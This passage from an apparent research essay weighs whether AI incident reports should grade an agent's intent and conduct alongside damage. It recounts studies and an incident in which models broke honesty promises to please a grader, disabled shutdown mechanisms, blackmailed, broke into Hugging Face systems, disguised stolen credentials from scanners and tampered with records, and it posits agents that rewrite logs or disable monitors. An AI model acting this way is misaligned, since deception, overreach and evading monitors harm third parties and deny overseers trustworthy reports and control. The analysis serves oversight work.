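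Researchers need practice at judging intent, and *Model Incrimination* provides six environments in which models do worrying things for reasons that aren't obvious. To investigate an incident, researchers also need to be able to replay it, which is possible only if the company kept the full transcript and a copy of the files from that time. Even then, an outside website the agent used may have changed.

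### Internal features and training history

Researchers can look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, as Anthropic did to find out when Claude Mythos 5.2 represented its situation as a test. These patterns can reveal concepts that don't appear in the text the model writes. But finding a concept inside a model doesn't show that it caused the action. A pattern associated with disapproval might be active in one part of the model while another part produces the action. To test for a causal link, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. Most such work has dealt with single steps or short pieces of reasoning, and it is much harder for an agent that runs for days.

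Training history can show where an agent's habit came from and where else it might appear. If a developer rewarded solutions that only looked correct, an agent that fakes a solution may be repeating what was rewarded in training, and it will probably do the same in similar tasks. Training history is evidence of a tendency more than of the reason for a particular act.

The search for a cause can also be inconclusive. After its models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic investigated but couldn't identify a single cause. It did find that what it called biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and suggested that newer training environments were responsible. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

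### A test of reward-seeking

A study by Højmark and colleagues combines varied conditions with training history. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the study calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

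Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with those preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that each could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.
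4. They compared how often the copies broke the promise.

Writing the grader's preference into the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed it, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted. Training the model to believe it was meant to avoid both problems.

The experiment used an earlier and a later version of o3, both from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

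| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues repeated the comparison across 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as the style of quotation marks. Later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with that of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more obedient to the documents in general.

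Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and 86 in a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests.

The strength of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and the results come from an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, which had safety training. In the earlier version, both sets of documents also made the model break promises much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The method can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further changes to itself. The results are good evidence that a belief about reward caused the behaviour, but not that the model had a lasting goal opposed to its overseers.

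### The sceptics' case

Many alarming stories about AI models have turned out to have duller explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions not to, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated in 2025 and found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers clarified that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared. If the models had been trying to keep themselves running, they should have resisted the clearer instruction too.

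Hopman and colleagues examined models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. The prompt had asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that line, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. That line therefore accounted for most of the behaviour, though 18% is still a high rate.

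Other sceptics doubt that models have goals steady enough to oppose anyone. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into systematic ones, which recur every time a model attempts a task and might reflect a wrong goal, and scattered ones, which no single goal explains. As tasks got harder and the reasoning longer, scattered errors made up a growing share of the total. A system that fails in this way could do serious damage without having a plan for an investigator to find.

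Another objection, which Ward and colleagues attribute to Murray Shanahan, is that words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" encourage people to treat AI systems as if they were human. They reply that a testable definition lets people use familiar words precisely. But they concede that their definition assumes a system that adapts nearly optimally to changes, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

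These are good reasons not to infer a motive from one striking transcript, but they are weaker reasons for reassurance. One of the ten "benign" explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview took risks its users wouldn't have endorsed because it was too eager to finish their tasks. That counts against the idea that the model held a grudge, but if it knew the users would object, its actions were misaligned by the essay's own definition. Similarly, real instructions are often ambiguous, and an overseer would want to know that a model sometimes resolves the ambiguity by disabling its off switch.

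The reason for a model's behavior matters mostly because it changes the remedy. If a model deletes monitoring code because it is confused, a simple filter that asks for approval before destructive commands may be enough. A model that is trying to escape monitoring will look for a way around the filter. Such a model, if capable, would also tend to act where it could plausibly claim it made a mistake, so an innocent explanation will be least reassuring in the most serious cases.

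METR has accepted part of the sceptics' argument. In its assessment of AI companies' agents, it gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents, the incentives that training creates and the companies' own attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

### Investigating after an incident

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst of them in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would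 also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models in similar situations, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also have part of the training data removed to see how that affected the model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

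Wijk and colleagues carried out part of this programme at OpenAI, but their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. They also couldn't run the internal model, so they had far better evidence of what the agents wrote than of what the agents would have done if the facts had been different.

### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to do

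The transcripts are strongest as evidence of what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, but they checked samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts.

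A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept attacking but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. These agents evidently recognized an ethical limit on their own actions, so it is hard to argue that the rest were unaware of it. The confusion that explained the shutdown results therefore doesn't explain this attack.

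The agents' aims are less certain. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis detected an interest in the scorer in 97, an interest in task solutions or records of other attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The main motive seemed to be understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and getting solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

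One episode resembles the test that Ward and colleagues proposed. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was supposed to break into. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, the first agent seemed to lose interest in the attack. This would be expected if the attack was only a means to an end. But the transcript stops soon afterwards, so the agent may instead have run out of time.

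"Wanting to pass the task" also doesn't fully describe the agents' intent, because some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the group. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to end its run for an experiment, but agreed after others pressed it. Another set up a similar experiment but deleted it because the risk to its own task was too high. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Their loyalty to the group might therefore have been a trained habit applied where nobody wanted it, though the investigators did not look into this.

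The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer and also to get past automated security checks, for instance by disguising a stolen credential so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it. Reasoning about how to hide from people was rare and weak. The clearest examples were the harmless-looking labels on malicious changes.

This doesn't show that the agents were unwilling to deceive people. They believed an automated scorer would decide whether they passed, so they had little reason to think about human reviewers. To find out whether they would have treated a person differently, researchers would have to tell the same model that a person would read its transcript and decide whether it passed. The agents' silence is also hard to interpret. Only three to six considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did, but some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had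 no way to do it.

The attack resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, since a false belief about a grader shaped days of activity. It also weakens the sceptical argument that apparent misconduct usually comes from unclear instructions. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting goal opposed to the overseers, because nearly everything the agents are known to have written is consistent with trying to beat one benchmark. The obvious next experiment is to give the internal model long tasks with no scorer to fool and see whether it still evades its overseers, but at the time of the investigation even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it.

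## Whether a misaligned AI needs a separate severity axis

A company might reasonably leave intent out of its severity grades if even OpenAI couldn't establish whether its agents had a lasting goal. A separate axis for intent is still worth adding if, with damage and capability held fixed, it changes what people should expect or do next.

The script and the agent in the database example can't be compared fairly, because the agent is also far more capable. A better comparison uses two copies of one agent with the same permissions, each of which deletes $40,000 of live records. The mistaken agent believed the mislabelled database was a test copy, and it reported the deletion. The deceptive agent knew the records were live, deleted them to pass its test and rewrote the log. Any difference in what the company should expect or do must come from how the agents behaved.

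In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test for choosing the criteria in their escalation procedure. A criterion had to matter to the decision, have a precedent in other frameworks and work with the information people realistically have. They dropped the affected sector because an incident of a given severity needs the same international response in any sector. They also dropped intent, but it could still pass the test here, because an engineer repairing an agent faces a different decision from a government choosing whether to alert its neighbours.

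For some decisions the axis would add nothing. An insurer working out the cost of the lost records would get $40,000 for both agents.

### What deliberate conduct changes

If the company relabels the database, the mistaken agent should rarely repeat its error. The deceptive agent deleted the records because that was one way to pass a test. If the company blocks deletion, the agent may edit the test or copy the answer from somewhere it shouldn't look. Suppose each agent causes an incident once in 1,000 tasks. If the label caused 90% of the mistaken agent's errors, relabeling cuts its rate to one in 10,000. If the deceptive agent finds another forbidden way to pass half the time, blocking deletion cuts its rate only to one in 2,000.

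The evidence for this prediction is indirect. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 leaned towards the grader's preference across 14 coding evaluations, which suggests a general tendency more than a single exploit. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closed one of its agents' routes out of the test, and new agents found another within days. A direct test of the prediction would follow the same agents after a repair and count what they did instead, but neither case included one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats deception and the concealment of errors as warning signs, but it bases this on expert judgement, not a measured rate of recurrence.

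Deliberate conduct also makes past safety evidence less reliable. Suppose the company has logs from 2,000 earlier tasks, all clean. By the rule of three, that limits the incident rate to about 0.15%. The mistaken agent's error gives no reason to doubt those logs, but the deceptive agent has shown that it will rewrite a log, so a clean log is weak evidence wherever it had permission to edit one. If it had that permission in 1,500 of the tasks, only the other 500 count, and the limit rises to 0.6%.

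The remedies differ too. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into problems with how developers built the system, problems with the situation it was in, and errors it made in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They do this partly because different people can correct each kind. If hidden instructions on a webpage trick an agent into sending out private data, the developer can filter the agent's inputs, and the company using the agent can block untrustworthy sites.

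For the deceptive agent, the company would need to move the log out of its reach, check what other copies have done and ask the developer to change how training rewards a passed test. Ezell and his co-authors cite a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. If the developer penalised only the agent's incriminating notes, the agent might therefore stop writing them but continue the behaviour.

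*Risk Areas*, an online guide to AI safety, also groups risks by the kind of mitigation they need, and uses "misalignment" only for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm. This distinction is sensible if the purpose is to choose a mitigation.

### Harm follows capability and access

An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, whatever its goals, while a well-meaning agent with administrator rights can delete it by accident. A critic could conclude that companies should grade harm and restrict access without considering motives.

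This is largely right for setting permissions, but agents need some access to do useful work. When two agents have the same permissions, the difference in expected harm comes from what each would do with them.

The critic is also right that harm is what ultimately matters. A conduct grade is worth having only if it helps people forecast or prevent harm, and a favorable conduct grade should never lower the damage grade.

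### Intent and likelihood

NIST's attack worksheet uses intent to estimate likelihood and scores impact separately. On this view, the deceptive agent's incident is more likely than the mistaken agent's to lead to another, but it is no more severe.

As a point about the word "severity", this is correct, and "conduct grade" would be a better name for the new axis. The practical difficulty is deciding which event's likelihood has gone up. The agent's conduct raises the chance of incidents quite unlike the one that has just happened. Suppose the chance of a $5 million loss in the next year is 0.1% with the mistaken agent and 2% with the deceptive one:

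0.001 × $5,000,000 = $5,000

0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

An assessor who scores only the hazard "agent deletes $40,000 of records" will miss this difference. On the US military's matrix, that hazard can't be rated above Medium, however often it happens. The assessor could capture the difference by adding a hazard such as "agent destroys records and backups to hide a failure" and using the deceptive agent's conduct to estimate its likelihood. A company that reliably did this after every incident wouldn't need another axis. Part of the case for a separate field is that it makes someone consider whether the agent's conduct points to another hazard.

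### Poor evidence of intent

Gomez, Harré and colleagues call intent "rarely determinable at triage", the first quick sorting of incidents. Later investigation doesn't always help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that some of the best tools for studying misalignment may be fragile.

Even a fairly good reviewer would make many false accusations if deliberate cases were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incidents are deliberate, and a reviewer correctly identifies 80% of those but also misjudges 10% of the mistakes:

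| | Deliberate | Mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer calls it deliberate | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Reviewer calls it a mistake | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 30% of the incidents the reviewer calls deliberate actually are, compared with 5% of all incidents. The reviewer's label is therefore good enough for choosing which transcripts to read closely, but it is a poor basis for withdrawing a model.

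Graders can reduce the problem by asking a narrower question, as METR does when it scores knowing overreach in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) instead grades the worst action an agent took, regardless of the agent's state of mind. Software can work out the level from a record of the agent's actions, and a panel of AI judges ranked the cases in much the same order.

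The judges did share a tendency to misjudge chains of actions that become more serious step by step, such as when an agent copies a file to an outsider and then deletes the sent message. Since concealment often takes this form, a company that relies on AI judges for conduct grades should check such chains another way. Graders also need to be able to answer "unknown", which is different from finding no sign of a knowing breach.

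### Developers as judges of their own models

A developer who grades its own model has an incentive to choose the milder description. "Too eager to finish the task" sounds better than "deceptive", and both may fit the same transcript. The victim can use its own invoices to challenge a low damage figure, but usually only the developer has the agent's reasoning. Gomez and colleagues argue that for most types of AI incident, almost no one but developers can see the early signs, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them. They call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting.

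Outside review can limit leniency in grading. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with METR, which reviewed it (METR, 2026). When Anthropic revised the report, METR reviewed it again and published an appendix on how its two reviews differed. METR was reviewing a company's overall assessment of a model, but outsiders could check the grade of a single serious incident in a similar way.

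A simpler safeguard would be to assign the highest plausible conduct grade when the records don't show whether an agent knew what it was doing, and to keep that grade until the developer produces evidence for a lower one. This would give developers a reason to keep complete transcripts, but it wouldn't help with incidents they never report.

### Great harm without a hostile goal

The Hugging Face agents seem to have been trying to beat a benchmark. An axis that measured hostility would put them near the bottom, although they broke into another company and tampered with their own records. This is a good reason to measure knowing breaches and concealment instead, because an agent that does both for a test score would still rank high.

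Hägele and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, because they expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. To separate systematic errors from scattered ones, they generally ran each task at least 30 times and used this formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures systematic errors, and variance measures scattered ones. For example, if bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.06, scattered errors make up 0.06 ÷ 0.08, or 75%, of the total. How model size affected this share depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest.

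If most failures are scattered in this way, most incidents will get the lowest conduct grade and will be ranked by damage. That is a reason to keep the damage axis, but rare deliberate failures will be just as hard to repair. The same method can also be used to check an incident by rerunning it many times. An agent that deletes the records in 27 of 30 runs has a stable tendency, from either a wrong goal or a persistent misunderstanding, while one that fails differently each time probably has neither.

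The tests had clear right answers, and the researchers believed the models' training objectives fitted the tests reasonably well. They worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing. The Hugging Face attack looks more like that case. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined in, which is too consistent for scattered errors, although the agents were also influencing one another.

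### Harm and state of mind in criminal law

Criminal law has long graded harm and state of mind together. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is a set of model criminal laws that the institute adopted in 1962. By the 1985 edition, it had influenced new criminal codes in 34 US states. It distinguishes four states of mind, which Open Casebook's *Appendix* reproduces alongside the code's rules on killing.

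| State of mind | Meaning | Usual crime if someone dies | Maximum ordinary prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious aim | Murder | Life |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Murder | Life |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Manslaughter | 10 years |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Negligent homicide | 5 years |

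There are exceptions; for instance, recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life also counts as murder. But the victim's loss is the same in every row, so the differences in grade come from the killer's state of mind.

For damage to property, the American Law Institute used the amount of the loss as well. The grades for "criminal mischief" form a small grid, in 1962 dollars:

| Loss | Caused purposely | Caused recklessly |
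|---|---|---|
| More than $5,000 | Third-degree felony (up to 5 years) | Petty misdemeanour (up to 30 days) |
| More than $100, up to $5,000 | Misdemeanour (up to 1 year) | Petty misdemeanour |
| More than $25, up to $100 | Petty misdemeanour | Petty misdemeanour |
| $25 or less | Violation | Violation |

Someone who purposely wrecks a $40,000 machine could therefore go to prison for five years, while someone who wrecks it recklessly faces at most 30 days. Purpose makes no difference if the loss is $20. Pennsylvania has enacted a version that keeps the $5,000 threshold for intentional damage.

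Under the code, a judge deciding whether to send somebody to prison should consider separately whether the crime caused or threatened serious harm, whether the defendant expected it to, and whether the circumstances are likely to recur. An AI developer could usefully ask the same three questions after an incident.

### Attempts that fail

An outcome-based scale gives a failed attempt a low grade unless it also counts potential harm. The Model Penal Code generally grades an attempt the same as the completed crime. If the person who set out to wreck the $40,000 machine fails to damage it, the attempt is still a third-degree felony. The main exception is for the most serious crimes, so attempted murder carries a maximum of ten years instead of life. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a legal commentary, the code is meant to reach people who have "manifested a propensity to engage in dangerous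 criminal activity". Judging that propensity means predicting what people will do from what they have already tried to do.

US jurisdictions differ on whether to grade attempts as severely as completed crimes. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Grading of criminal attempt* follows the code, with an exception for murder, but some jurisdictions still grade attempts lower, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

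*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its levels run from 0, where the agent refuses an attacker's hidden instruction or completes only the user's request, to 6, where it sends content to an outsider and then deletes the record. If the agent attempts an attacker's action but a defence has removed the tool it needs, the grade is 1, whatever the action would have done. This makes sense for comparing defences, since a defence that stops an attack deserves credit. But an overseer would learn little from that grade about what the agent would do under a weaker defence.

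The code also has rules about when an attempt counts, and some of them would suit AI agents. The person must have taken a "substantial step" that strongly confirms the criminal purpose, such as breaking into the building where they plan to commit the crime. An idea in an agent's reasoning wouldn't meet that standard, but a blocked command to switch off a monitor probably would.

Giving up a crime is a defence only if it is complete and voluntary. It doesn't count if the person stopped because getting caught had become more likely, or decided to wait for a better moment. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that stops editing a log when a monitor appears should get little credit, while one that stops because it finds that the records belong to a real customer should get more.

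### Limits of the comparison

Criminal courts give the accused the benefit of the doubt. When a crime's grade depends on state of mind, UMKC School of Law's text of the *Model Penal Code* sets it at the lowest grade that the proof supports for any material element. That is fair when somebody may go to prison, but a company that pauses an agent by mistake mostly loses time, so it can start from the highest plausible grade and lower it later.

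The American Law Institute also didn't generally require people to know that their conduct was illegal. Someone who purposely smashes a neighbour's window usually can't escape liability by saying he didn't know it was against the law. But whether an AI agent knew the rule should be a large part of what a conduct grade records. An agent that purposely deletes records because it thinks it has permission needs clearer instructions, but one that knows it doesn't have permission may ignore those too.

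Recklessness is particularly hard to transfer to AI. Under the code, the person's behaviour must depart grossly from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation. Juries share some idea of such a person, but developers have not agreed on how a suitably careful AI agent would behave, and what counts as careful may change with each generation of models.

Finally, a verdict concerns one person, while a model can run as thousands of copies. Evidence that one copy knowingly deceived its overseers is a reason to check all the copies. The developer can also retrain the model, and the old grade may then no longer apply. A conduct grade should therefore specify the model version and the conditions it ran under.

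### Four designs, four incidents

A company that records conduct still has to decide how conduct should affect the ranking of incidents. The following four incidents are invented. Damage runs from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers losses under $10,000, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, and the higher levels are illustrative. Conduct runs from 1 to 4: 1 is no knowing breach, 2 is a knowing breach that the agent reports, 3 is a knowing breach that it conceals, and 4 is an attempt to disable or escape oversight.

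| Incident | What happened | Damage | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | An agent deletes live records that somebody had labelled a test copy, costing $3 million | 4 | 1 |
| Blocked escape | An agent tries to switch off its monitor and copy passwords to an outside server, but a firewall and access controls stop it | 1 | 4 |
| Open shortcut | An agent knowingly skips a required approval, costing $200,000, and says so in its summary | 3 | 2 |
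| Doubtful report | An agent reports safety checks that never ran, costing $2,000, but a broken tool may have told it they had passed | 1 | 3, unconfirmed |

The company could multiply the damage and conduct grades into one score, or keep conduct as a second axis. It could also rank incidents by damage but move one to the top if there is credible evidence that the agent tried to deceive, disable or escape its overseers. The smallest change would be to keep the damage ranking as it is and flag any breach that may have been knowing for a specialist investigator.

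| Design | Ranking, most urgent first | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merged score | Open shortcut (6); wrong label and blocked escape (4 each); doubtful report (3) | Puts a moderate incident above both extreme ones, and gives the same score to incidents that need different responses |
| Second axis | By damage: wrong label, open shortcut, then the other two level. By conduct: blocked escape, doubtful report, open shortcut, wrong label | Gives no rule for choosing between the two lists, and can make an unconfirmed grade look firm |
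| Override | Blocked escape and doubtful report; wrong label; open shortcut | May put a broken tool ahead of a $3 million loss |
| Flag | Wrong label; open shortcut; blocked escape and doubtful report level. All but wrong label go to an investigator | Leaves the blocked escape at the bottom of the main list |

Changing the formula doesn't fix the merged score. If the company adds the grades instead of multiplying them, the first three incidents all score 5 and the doubtful report scores 4. Any formula has to weigh financial damage against conduct, and nobody has a good way to decide how many dollars of damage equal an attempt to switch off a monitor. An engineer who sees only the final number also can't tell whether to restore a backup or change the passwords.

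The second axis keeps that information. Mylius has shown that a database can record intent and harm in separate fields. The company needs a common ranking for the wrong label and the blocked escape if the same three engineers restore data and contain agents, but not if a separate team does each job.

The override works best for the blocked escape, since the agent may try again before the company has finished assessing its losses. How well it works overall depends on where the company sets the trigger. If suspicion of deception is enough and the reviewer is no better than the one in the earlier example, about 70% of the alarms will be false. A narrower trigger, such as a recorded command to disable a monitor, would remove the doubtful report from the top level, but it would do so even if the agent had lied. Neither version catches the open shortcut, although an agent that habitually skips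 approvals could eventually cause a much larger loss.

A flag needs the least evidence because a mistaken one wastes only some of an investigator's time. But the investigator may have no authority to act on it. If the staff who can stop an agent handle incidents in order of damage, they will reach the blocked escape last, and the agent could keep running for days with the same access.

The company could combine the designs by recording damage and conduct separately, reserving the override for attempts against its monitors or containment, and flagging unclear cases. Separate teams would then handle the blocked escape and the wrong label at the same time. If only one team were available, it would handle the escape first. An investigator would examine the doubtful report and the open shortcut. If the tool's own records showed that it had wrongly reported a pass, the company would lower one conduct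 grade from 3 to 1, repair the tool and leave the damage grades unchanged.
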